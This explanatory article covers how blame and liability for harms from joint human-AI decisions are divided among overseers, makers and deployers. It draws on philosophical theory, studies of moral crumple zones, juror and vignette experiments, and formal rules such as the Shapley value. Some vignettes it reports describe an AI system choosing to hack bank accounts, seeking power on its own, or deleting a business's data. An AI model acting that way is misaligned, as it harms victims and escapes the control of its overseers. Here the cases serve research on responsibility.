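# Dividing responsibility between human overseers and AI systems in joint decisions

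## What is being divided, and between whom?

Dividing responsibility between human overseers and AI systems means deciding, when their joint decision harms someone, how much of the harm each person or company behind the decision must answer for. Typically, a person has some authority over what an AI system does, as when a driver sits in a car that steers itself, a doctor reads a scan that software has already marked, or a pilot watches an autopilot. If the car hits a cyclist, the driver may have looked away, and the company that built the car may have designed it in a way that makes drivers more likely to look away. Courts, insurers and accident investigators have to divide responsibility for such harms. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal rules for doing so, but the rules often give different results.

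Joint decisions often involve three parties. The overseer is the person who advises on, approves, monitors or can override the AI system's decision. The maker is the company that designs the system, including its warnings and controls. The deployer is the organisation, such as an airline or hospital, that uses the system and sets the overseer's workload, training and instructions. The European Union's AI Act makes much the same distinction but calls the maker the "provider". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that the provider's responsibility for design and updates lasts as long as the system is in operation.

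### Cause, blame and liability

The word "responsible" can mean several things. Causal responsibility concerns what produced an outcome, and even ice on a road can have it. Moral blame requires more than causation. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) gives the example of a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure, whom we would not normally criticise. Legal liability is a duty to pay, or exposure to punishment, under the rules of a particular jurisdiction. It can exist without blame, as when an employer owes damages for an employee's mistake. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) notes, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, that incentives may give the law a reason to hold people to account for outcomes they did not author. Most formal rules start from causal contributions and produce numbers, and people need a separate justification for reading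 those numbers as blame or liability.

One can also ask two different questions about responsibility: who answers for a harm that has happened, and who must prevent the next one. The answers can differ. For example, an inattentive driver may deserve most of the blame for a crash, while only the maker can change the alert in every car of that model. The two questions are hard to keep apart in practice, because any settled way of deciding who answers for a harm gives people reasons to behave differently afterwards. Braham and van Hees confine their theory to the first question, but even they describe moral blame as a "weak" incentive device.

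Braham and van Hees use the standard philosophical conditions for blame. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if their conduct came from a suitably autonomous choice and was a causal factor in the outcome, and if they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. We also judge people differently depending on whether they knew, or should have known, what their conduct could lead to. Braham and van Hees set this aside by assuming that everyone knows which combination of actions leads to which result and is uncertain only about what the others will do. That is a strong assumption for an overseer, because the difficulty of the job may be that nobody can tell from the screen when the system is wrong.

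On this theory, people are also not to blame if they had no reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing to a harm. Braham and van Hees describe a driver who hands over a car to an armed hijacker, who then uses it in a bank robbery. The driver's choice contributed to the robbery, but nobody could reasonably ask the driver to choose death instead. A reviewer with eight seconds per case is in a milder version of the same position. But a person can have a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing even if the harm would have happened anyway. If two snipers fire at the same victim, and the second would have fired whatever the first did, the first is still to blame, because the first could have avoided being one of the causes.

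### Why the AI system's share falls on someone else

An AI system cannot pay damages, because the law does not treat it as a person who can owe anything. The law firm Freshfields reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, started from this premise in a July 2026 statement on AI harms under English private law. Some American states have written it into statute, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

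This could change. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has raised legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical option" but has not proposed any reform, according to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025). Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the reasons in favour include filling gaps in liability and encouraging innovation by separating developers from liability. Those two aims conflict, because an AI system with legal personality but no money could not compensate anyone unless someone else funded it. For now, any share of responsibility that a rule gives to "the AI" falls to the maker or the deployer.

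With an ordinary tool, it is fairly easy to say who is responsible. On the traditional view, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes it, the operator answers for what a machine does, or sometimes the manufacturer does if the machine departs from its specification. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines break this arrangement and create a "responsibility gap". As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, the manufacturer cannot foresee how the machine will act, and it is hard to hold the manufacturer responsible for something it does not control. On this argument, society must either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for what it does. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) briefly maps the large literature on the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, some writers think the problem has no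 solution, and others propose remedies, such as a form of vicarious responsibility.

The argument seems weaker for financial liability than for blame. A maker may be unable to predict which output will go wrong and still know that some will, and roughly how often. That is enough to price the risk, even if it is not enough to justify blame. A second kind of gap does not depend on machines being unpredictable. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) uses the term for outcomes of a group decision for which no single member is responsible. An overseer and a maker who can each blame the other risk producing such an outcome.

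Some philosophers would close part of the gap by blaming the AI system. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, defend this for a limited sense of blame, in which an agent is blameworthy when its action expresses something morally bad about it. They imagine a taxi driver who cares only about profit and runs over a man lying in a dark lane because stopping would take time. The driver shows a lack of good will, and they argue that the conduct of some AI systems, such as self-driving cars, can show the same lack. Keshet denies that systems built like today's language models can be blameworthy, because blame requires an agent to have states that mean something to the agent itself and to be able to take an action as its own. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Keshet thinks that the outputs of language models,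 like the thermometer's readings, are about things only because the people who use them interpret them that way.

The dispute depends on whether something can care too little about people if nothing matters to it. The answer makes less difference to how responsibility for harm is divided than one might expect. Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Altehenger and colleagues say that blame in their sense does not imply that the system deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. Even if they are right that a car can be ruthless, someone else has to pay the cyclist's hospital bill.

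### Four kinds of oversight

How much an overseer can fairly answer for depends on what the job allows them to do. Sometimes the AI system advises and a person decides, like a judge who sees a computed risk of reoffending before passing sentence. In other cases the system proposes a complete decision and a person approves it. A person with the power to take over may instead monitor a system that acts on its own, like an operator watching a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. Or the person may only review the system's work afterwards. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors periodically read logs of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers.

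Baum and Laux sort these by causal role. Someone who decides or approves is a "gate", since nothing happens without that person's contribution. Someone who monitors is a "switch": the system runs by default and the person can redirect it. The line between the two can look thin on a screen. A system that acts if the human approves has a gate, and a system that gives the human ten seconds to veto has a switch. Review afterwards is also corrective, but it comes too late for the decision under review and can only change later ones. (Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for people who are prepared and placed to monitor and intervene, so a person who clicks "approve" all day without judgment would not count. The wider usage, which includes that person, is the one that matters for blame, because that person may well get some.)

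According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval tends to turn into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, people who monitor become less vigilant over time, and people who review aggregate results see individual harms late. When AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps, people cannot approve every action. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) regard a human in the decision chain as the current default, and many expect a move towards monitoring.

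If they are right, a growing share of the overseers' failures will be failures to act, which are hard for any theory of causation to handle. Baum and Laux hold that a monitor who watches and deliberately lets an output pass makes no causal difference to that output. Braham and van Hees count omissions as possible causes, but then they need a way to keep the list of causes from growing endlessly. In an example they borrow, a neighbour promises to water a plant but forgets, and it dies. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, but nobody blames her, because we decided whose conduct to examine before we started. Any rule for dividing responsibility depends on the same kind of decision. If an analysis of a hospital error includes only the doctor and the software company, the hospital will get no share of the responsibility, whatever staffing level it chose.

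One person can also hold several of these positions at once. In a car that Baum and Laux describe, the driver must confirm lane changes, can override the choice of route, and cannot correct the emergency braking because it happens too fast. Whether the driver was overseeing the car therefore depends on the function.

### Division rules and a worked example

A division rule is a function. It takes the facts of a joint decision (who did what, what each could have done instead, and what harm each combination would bring) and gives each party a share of the harm. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define the total to be shared as the gap between the best result that the parties could have achieved together and the result they can expect from their actual conduct. With $H$ for expected harm, that is

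$$\Delta = H(\text{actual conduct}) - H(\text{best joint conduct}).$$

An axiom is a condition that a rule must meet in every possible case. The axiom of efficiency, for example, requires the shares to add up exactly to $\Delta$. People argue about axioms because they can agree on a general condition more easily than on a number, and because one axiom alone settles little. A rule that gives everybody zero blame is useless, but Triantafyllou and colleagues observe that it satisfies every axiom on their main list except efficiency.

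Suppose one maker and one overseer can each be careful or careless. For example, a careless maker ships confusing alerts, and a careless overseer stops checking. The table gives the expected harm per year, in arbitrary units, for a basic case and two variants.

| Conduct | Basic case | Powerless overseer | Either lapse is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the maker careless | 30 | 100 | 100 |
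| Only the overseer careless | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Both careless | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Both parties are in fact careless. Ten units of harm would occur even if both were careful, so the avoidable harm to divide is $100 - 10 = 90$. In the basic case, the maker's carelessness alone would add 20 and the overseer's alone would add 10, which accounts for 30 of the 90. The other 60 arise only when both are careless, because a careful overseer catches most of the errors of a bad design, and most inattention does little harm when the design is good. Assigning each party the harm its care would have prevented does not solve the problem, because a careful maker would have prevented 80 and a careful overseer 70, for a total of 150, far more than there is to divide. Division rules differ largely in how they assign the 60 units.

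When the overseer is powerless, the maker's carelessness adds the full 90 and the overseer's adds nothing. Examples are the driver during emergency braking and a person monitoring a system whose override button has no effect. People often blame such an overseer anyway, even though it seems obvious that the overseer should get no share. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone.

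In the remaining variant, either lapse alone adds the full 90. An example is a treatment that is safe only if the software selects the right drug and the nurse connects the right line. When both fail, the harm would have happened even if only one of them had failed. If that excuses both, nobody is responsible for any of the 90.

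## Why does blame settle on the nearest human?

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares overseers who are blamed despite having almost no power to the crumple zone of a car, which folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, these overseers protect the technology. The public still believes that the system is sound, and the human operator becomes "the faulty feature of the system".

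One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the operators directly how much water was left, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, which made the accident much worse. But managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor, though the clogged pipe behind the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and designers had decided what the control room would display. The *Los Angeles Times* reported "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish notes that "human error" usually means operators' errors, not designers'. Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems at the plant and called for better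 control rooms, wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

Elish argues that automation spreads control over designers, managers, regulators and operators while responsibility stays with the operators, though she does not deny that they made mistakes. For decades, US aviation rules have made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, although software now does most of the flying. Certification makes the mismatch worse, because an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, as it did on Air France Flight 447 after speed sensors froze, the autopilot has not malfunctioned by the certification standard, and the pilot takes the blame.

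This is why Elish calls a moral crumple zone more than a scapegoat. Somebody has to pick a scapegoat, usually to escape blame, but a crumple zone can form without anyone intending it, because the job description, the certificate and the first news reports all point to the same person. It can also benefit a company. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that providers of AI systems shift liability to users by putting a "human in the loop". In its example, a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot takes the blame for missing a dangerous recommendation.

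Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. Because of a software error, it indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians delivered another. The press blamed the computer. Elish points to two differences from Three Mile Island. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, apart from patients' reports of pain, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island knew but lacked the information to fix the problem. If Elish is right, the people most at risk of unfair blame are those with some control, or the appearance of it.

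These are a few famous accidents, and in most of them the operators did make serious mistakes. The cases cannot show how much blame the operators would have received for the same conduct without a machine. Researchers can test this in experiments by keeping a person's conduct fixed and changing everything else.

### How much blame is too much?

We can say that people blame an overseer too much only if we have a standard for the right amount of blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of standard matters. In the study, 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases where a generative AI system had contributed to harm, for example by deleting a business's data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user who gave it instructions and the system itself. After learning that the system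 could not legally bear fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

Of the jurors, 36% had given the AI system some fault in at least one case. Three of them had each assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. One moved the system's 15% to the deployer. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to about 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. The third cut the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

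Whether the data show a widespread bias or a minority habit depends on who ought to answer for the AI system. If a deployer should answer for its system as an employer answers for an employee, only the first juror got it right, and fault "leaked" to the user or the victim in 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the system. Proportional scaling is also a respectable standard, since American courts commonly use it when one wrongdoer cannot pay. By that standard, the second juror did nothing odd, and fault leaked in only 27% of verdicts.

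Elish's standard is that nobody should bear more blame than their control over the outcome warrants. Many experimenters instead use equal treatment as the standard, and check whether people judge the same conduct differently when a machine is involved. Unequal treatment is easier to measure, but measuring it does not establish which of two unequal ratings was right.

### Drivers, bank clerks and hackers

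The best-known experiments concern cars. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues described a car with a main driver and a standby driver, whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. In the most relevant scenario, the main driver heads for a pedestrian, the standby driver does nothing and the pedestrian dies. In the first study, 786 Americans rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

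| Main driver | Standby driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of standby driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

People blamed a human driver about equally whether the partner was a human or a machine, but they blamed a machine 11 to 15 points less when it shared the car with a human. The human's share of the blame grew mostly because of this drop. When only the standby driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian, the ratings were nearly equal, at 87 for a human and 84 for a machine. People also rated both kinds of driver as equally competent, so they did not expect less of the machine.

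Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) published these studies along with two more, in which people read realistic newspaper reports of a crash where both drivers had failed. Among 375 participants, the human's rating was about 11 points higher than the machine's. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it was only 2.6 points higher, compared with 17 in the first study. Awad and Levine count this as a replication, and the human got more blame in 33 of 40 demographic groups. They also warn that juries may let carmakers off too easily, but this warning seems stronger than the evidence supports, because the effect was smallest in the largest and most representative sample.

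Blame shifts to the human more consistently when nobody knows who made the mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four online studies with about 300 to 600 participants each. In each study, a team of two at a bank had mishandled loan applications, for instance by discriminating against some applicants. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two. They assigned the human 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI system than when it was another human. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the human and might be expected to blame the AI.

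Nyilasy and his colleagues think people blame the human because they see the AI system as less autonomous. The system seems to carry out a task within limits that others have set, so the human looks like the one who could have questioned the result. In the study that measured perceived autonomy, it accounted for a little under half of the shift (5.3 of 12.2 points). The sliders may account for some of the rest. They ran only between the person and the software, so participants who thought the bank or the maker was responsible could not say so, and those who found it absurd to blame software had to blame the person.

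Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, made a more direct comparison by swapping the roles of human and AI. In their story, one party gives an instruction and the other hacks bank accounts. The instruction is either to hack or only to make money, in which case the idea of hacking comes from the other party. Groups of about 50 to 80 people rated versions in which a human instructs an AI system or the system instructs a human. The table gives the average blame out of 100.

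| Conduct | When a human did it | When an AI system did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose hacking as a way to get money | 94 | 74 |

People gave the human 20 to 40 more points of blame than the AI system for the same conduct. Carro and Lagnado also explain this by autonomy, since a human can refuse an order. But the human did not always get the most blame in a given story. When a user asked only for money and the AI system chose to hack, people gave the system 74 points and the user 50. Blame seems to go first to whoever chose the harmful act, and people readily say that a machine chose it if the story makes that clear. In an ordinary accident that is rarely clear, and it is easier to picture the human making a choice.

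This may also be why findings in the wider literature differ on who gets more blame. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed the system more than the human, and a healthcare study in which people blamed the two about equally. The experiments differ in who made the mistake, who had a choice and which parties people could blame, and each difference can change the result.

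### Does control make a difference?

Blaming overseers in proportion to their control would be largely fair. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference paper, provides the clearest test of whether people do this. In its first experiment, 260 people read about an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency. The system wrongly classifies a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. The nurse either has to authorise each decision (in the loop), can intervene when necessary (on the loop) or has no part once the system is running (out of the loop). Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

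The nurse got almost the same rating in the loop as on it, so Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate, who must approve a decision, and a switch, who can redirect it, made hardly any difference. Taking the nurse out of the loop changed the rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect and presumably a drop. People therefore care about control, but they seem to treat it as something a person either has or lacks. That may be defensible here, since either nurse could have saved the patient and one can reasonably think that failing to stop an error is as bad as approving it. It becomes a mistake when the nurse on the loop is watching forty patients at once and has little practical ability to intervene.

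A second experiment, with 520 people, varied the quality of the design. In some versions the system met two conditions for meaningful human control that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed: it responded to the reasons that the people concerned would consider decisive, and its behaviour could be traced to at least one person who understood it. When the system did not meet these conditions, people blamed the IT staff and the board more, but the nurse's rating did not change. This result fits half of Elish's argument, since bad design did not excuse the nearest human, but people also blamed those responsible for the design.

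People assign some blame even to humans who had no control. In Awad and colleagues' second study, the occupant of a fully automated car that killed a pedestrian got a rating of about 30. In one of Carro and Lagnado's versions, the AI system decided by itself to seek power and hacked banks to fund this. The user still got 49 for blame, the same as a user who had asked the system to make money. However, people also blame companies this way. The industry side got 36 when the human driver of an ordinary car failed to avoid a pedestrian. Some of the blame that falls on a powerless overseer may therefore be what people give to anyone a questionnaire asks about.

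Authority over the machine brings a further kind of exposure. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, showed 50 people 16 simulated journeys in which a human and an AI driver shared a car and failed to reach work on time. The human knew about road closures and the AI driver knew about traffic jams. At some point the AI driver asked whether to switch drivers, or to carry on if it was already driving. The human decided, and whoever was then in control drove the rest of the way. The researchers predicted the human's responsibility with the formula

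$$r_H = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 E + \alpha_3 C + \alpha_4 EC.$$

Here $E$ is the probability that a driver who knew what the human knew would have made the other choice, and $C$ is the probability that the other choice would have got them to work on time. The weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$ come from fitting the formula to people's answers. The last term lets the two considerations reinforce each other, so people can judge the human especially harshly for rejecting an option that was sensible and would have worked.

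The formula's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the average ratings of the human on each journey. Time at the wheel correlated with those ratings at only 0.38. For the AI driver, time at the wheel was the better predictor, at 0.96, though these ratings varied little. On average, people seem to have judged the AI driver by how much it drove and the human by what the human could have decided. Because the human could hand over control, people can ask "what if you had chosen differently?", and an overseer faces that question after every accident.

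The evidence for this is not strong. The journeys in each pair were identical except that in one, the other choice would have succeeded. People rated the human only about 6.5 points higher in that case, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 14. Participants also differed a good deal. Time at the wheel was the best predictor for 21 of the 50 and the full formula for only 3, so the formula describes an average that few people match.

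Blame also depends on who else the account mentions. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, people blamed the user less and the AI system about as much as before. When the researchers described the system as two components, a language model and a tool that carries out its plans, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same. Early news reports of an accident tend to mention a driver or a pilot and seldom an interface designer, so readers can hardly blame the designer.

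### Can overseers earn extra blame?

One could accept all of these findings and still deny that people treat overseers unfairly. A lifeguard who falls asleep does no more to cause a drowning than the sunbathers on the beach, but we blame the lifeguard, whose job was to watch the water. Similarly, a safety driver or a reviewing doctor has agreed to catch the machine's errors, and is often paid to do so. If blame depends on duties as well as causes, an overseer can deserve more blame than their causal contribution alone would justify. Equal treatment of overseer and machine is then the wrong standard, because the machine has not agreed to any duty.

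Ordinary judgements of blame seem to follow duties. Nguyen and colleagues asked their jurors whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and was able to. They used the answers to rank the parties. For unintentional harms, parties with both the obligation and the ability ranked highest. When two parties had different ranks, jurors gave the higher one at least as much fault as the lower one in 84% of cases, compared with about 58% if they had assigned the same shares at random. Even Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

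The argument from duty is good, but it covers only duties that a person can carry out. Elish cites decades of research showing that people who monitor automation lose attention and skill, and do badly when they suddenly have to take over in an emergency. A driver who watches a film has broken a duty that almost anyone could keep, but one who reacts a second too late after watching an empty road for three hours may have done as well as most people would. Agreeing to the job does not change that, particularly if the maker or deployer knew about the research and the driver did not. This suggests a better test for a moral crumple zone than causal share or equal treatment: people over-blame an overseer when they hold the overseer to a duty without asking whether anyone in that position could have met it.

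Even when the overseer deserves blame, the maker may deserve no less, because blame has no fixed total. In Awad and colleagues' study of cars with shared control, the ratings of the human and the machine added up to about 130 out of 100, and in the hospital experiment people blamed the designers more without blaming the nurse less. Compensation does have a fixed total, so if a court assigns the overseer 40% of the damages for failing in their duty, and each party pays only its own share, the maker and the deployer do not pay that 40%, however bad the design was.

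## How does the Shapley value share out blame?

A rule for dividing compensation has to assign all avoidable harm to someone, including the 60 units in the worked example that arise only when both parties are careless. The best-known way to assign them is a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what partners gain by working together. Economists later used it to divide shared costs, and computer scientists have used it to divide blame.

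Shapley's rule starts from a cooperative game, which is a function $v$ that gives a number to every coalition, meaning every subset of the parties. For harm, $v(S)$ is the harm that the parties in $S$ add by their actual conduct when everyone outside $S$ is careful. The members of a coalition need not have cooperated or even met. In the basic case, with $M$ for the maker and $O$ for the overseer,

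$$v(\emptyset) = 0, \quad v(\{M\}) = 20, \quad v(\{O\}) = 10, \quad v(\{M,O\}) = 90.$$

Now imagine that both parties start out careful and become careless one at a time. If the maker goes first, its carelessness adds 20 and the overseer's then adds 70. If the overseer goes first, the overseer adds 10 and the maker adds 80. Both orders are imaginary and there is no reason to prefer either, so the rule takes the average:

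$$\phi_M = \tfrac{1}{2}(20 + 80) = 50, \qquad \phi_O = \tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 70) = 40.$$

Each party gets the harm that its carelessness would have caused alone, plus half of the 60. With $n$ parties, the average runs over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The difference in brackets is party $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

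A powerless overseer adds nothing to the harm in either order, so the overseer gets 0 and the maker gets all 90. When either lapse alone is enough to cause the harm, whoever goes first adds 90 and the other adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each party 45, so neither is excused by the other's lapse.

### Why only one rule is left

Averaging over imaginary orders, which can look arbitrary, is usually defended on the grounds that no other rule satisfies four axioms. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) sets them out in their modern form. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to $v(N)$, the total to divide. Symmetry gives the same share to two parties who would add the same harm to every coalition containing neither of them. The null-player axiom gives nothing to a party who adds nothing to any coalition. Additivity requires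 that when a harm has several parts, such as injuries and property damage, dividing each part separately and adding up the results gives the same shares as dividing the total.

In the basic case, these axioms allow only one division of the 90 units, which consist of the maker's 20, the overseer's 10 and the joint 60. The overseer is a null player with respect to the 20, so the maker must take all of them, and the overseer must take the 10 for the same reason. The parties are interchangeable with respect to the 60, so each must take 30. By additivity, the totals must be 50 for the maker and 40 for the overseer. Any other cooperative game can be split into parts in the same way, although some parts can be negative.

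This argument relies heavily on additivity, which Basteck and Huettner think has less moral appeal than the other axioms. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, showed that the Shapley value can be derived without it. He kept efficiency and symmetry and added strong monotonicity: if a party's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one case as in another, its share must be at least as large too. A party who makes the same marginal contributions in two cases must therefore get the same share in both. Strong monotonicity differs from performance monotonicity, which the Shapley value can violate.

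An imagined case shows why that is enough. Either party's carelessness alone adds 20, and the two together add 100. The parties are interchangeable, so each gets 50. The maker adds 20 if it goes first and 80 if it goes second, exactly as in the basic case, so it must get 50 there too. That leaves 40 for the overseer. Young's proof covers any number of parties by starting from a symmetric case and changing it step by step.

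Strong monotonicity is easier to defend than additivity as a principle about blame, since it reflects the idea that people should answer for the difference they make. But it also rules out reducing one party's share just because the other's fault is much greater. Suppose the maker's design were so bad that it alone would add 500 units instead of 20, and the overseer's carelessness still added 10 or 70 depending on the order. The overseer's share would still be 40, while the maker's would rise to 530. That seems right for dividing a bill, but someone who thinks a small fault hardly counts next to an enormous one would not accept it for blame.

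### Two relatives of the rule

The Banzhaf index also averages marginal contributions, but it gives equal weight to every coalition of the other parties:

$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

With two parties, the Banzhaf index gives the same shares as the Shapley value. With three it usually does not, and the shares may no longer add up to the total harm, a property called efficiency. Suppose the deployer joins the maker and the overseer, and 90 units of harm occur only if all three are careless. Each party makes a difference to one of the four possible coalitions of the others, so each pays a quarter of the harm, or 22.5, and the victim is left 22.5 short. If carelessness by any two is enough, each party makes a difference to two of the four coalitions and pays 45, for a total of 135. The lack of efficiency matters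 little in a measure of influence, but it is a serious flaw in a rule for paying damages. Scaling the shares to fit the total fixes this, but the shares are then no longer additive.

The weighted Shapley value gives up symmetry instead. It gives each party a weight and divides what arises only jointly in proportion to those weights. If the maker's weight is 2 and the overseer's is 1, they divide the 60 units into 40 and 20, and their shares become 60 and 30. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, argue that equal treatment is unrealistic when, for example, one partner has to work much harder than the other for a project to succeed. They prove that the weighted Shapley values are exactly the rules that satisfy a set of axioms without symmetry, but the axioms do not determine the weights.

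Using a larger weight to represent a party's stricter duty reduces that party's share when either lapse is enough to cause the harm. Giving the maker a weight of 2 then leaves it with only 30 and the overseer with 60. This happens because a larger weight makes a party more likely to come last in the imaginary order, and the last party completes the harm when both lapses are necessary but adds nothing when one is sufficient. Kalai and Samet describe a mirror-image family of rules for dividing costs, which would give the maker 60 and the overseer 30 when either lapse is enough. But in the basic case, that family gives the maker 40 and the overseer 50. A court that wanted the maker to bear more therefore could not apply the same weight to every accident.

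### From harm to blame

So far $v$ has measured harm. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, instead let it measure how blameworthy a group is, and use the Shapley value to divide that among the members. They build on a definition for one person by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. If the person did $a$ and could have done $a'$, the degree of blameworthiness relative to $a'$ is

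$$\delta \cdot \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}.$$

Here $\delta$ is how much more likely the person believed the harm to be under $a$ than under $a'$ (zero if it was no more likely), $c$ is the cost of each action to the person, and $N$ sets how much costs matter. The person's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives. An overseer who could have cut the risk by 0.6, at an extra cost equal to a quarter of $N$, would have a degree of blameworthiness of $0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.45$.

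This definition fails for groups. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine a lake with 100 fishermen, where all the fish will die if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, so each overfishes and gets almost no blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask how far a group could have reduced the risk by coordinating, and at what cost. The answer gives every coalition a degree of blame. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only way to divide a group's blame among its members that satisfies his axioms.

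In the main example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a good bill, and five members vote no. One of the five thought each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes, and changing her vote would have cost her 2,000 units. Given her beliefs and costs, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500 units, hers would be 0.120. A member who voted yes still gets 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others. By the same logic, a doctor who checks every alert properly but never reports that the alerts are confusing could get a small share of the blame.

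Under this definition, people can also be blameworthy for harm they could not have prevented. A driver who watches a film, believing that the override works, can be blameworthy even if the override was broken and watching the road would have changed nothing. Friedenberg and Halpern let the analyst use the beliefs a person ought to have had, so a drunk driver's confidence in the override is no excuse. But the shares add up to the group's total blame only if the analyst applies the same beliefs and costs to everyone. If a court judged the driver by the driver's beliefs and the maker by the maker's, their shares could add up to more or less than any group total.

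In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) first identify the smallest coalitions that could have prevented the harm. They then set $v(S)$ to 1 if $S$ contains such a coalition and to 0 otherwise, and take the Shapley value of $v$. The result depends on which of two definitions of "could have prevented" they use. In the causal version, a coalition is responsible if different conduct by its members would have prevented the harm while everyone else kept to the same strategy. In the strategic version, the coalition must at some point have been able to guarantee a good outcome, given what its members knew and whatever the others did.

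Suppose medical software makes a wrong recommendation, the doctor accepts it and the patient is harmed. The causal version gives each side half the blame, since either a correct recommendation or a rejection would have saved the patient. The strategic version gives all the blame to a doctor who could tell that the recommendation was wrong. That doctor could still guarantee a good outcome, whereas the software's maker never could, because a doctor can also reject a correct recommendation. If the doctor could not tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, and rejecting a correct one would also harm the patient, neither side could guarantee a good outcome alone, so each again gets half the blame.

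Baier and her colleagues give an example with the same structure. Three accident victims need help, and four bystanders arrive one after another. The first and third help, and the second and fourth do not. The fourth gets all the strategic responsibility because she knew that the last victim depended on her, while the second gets none, although she behaved no better. Overseers, like the fourth bystander, are often the last people who can act. The strategic version fairly describes who had the last clear chance to prevent the harm, but as a rule for dividing damages it would free makers of liability whenever a competent overseer could have caught the error. Baier and her colleagues intend the numbers only for comparing parties within one game, under one notion of responsibility.

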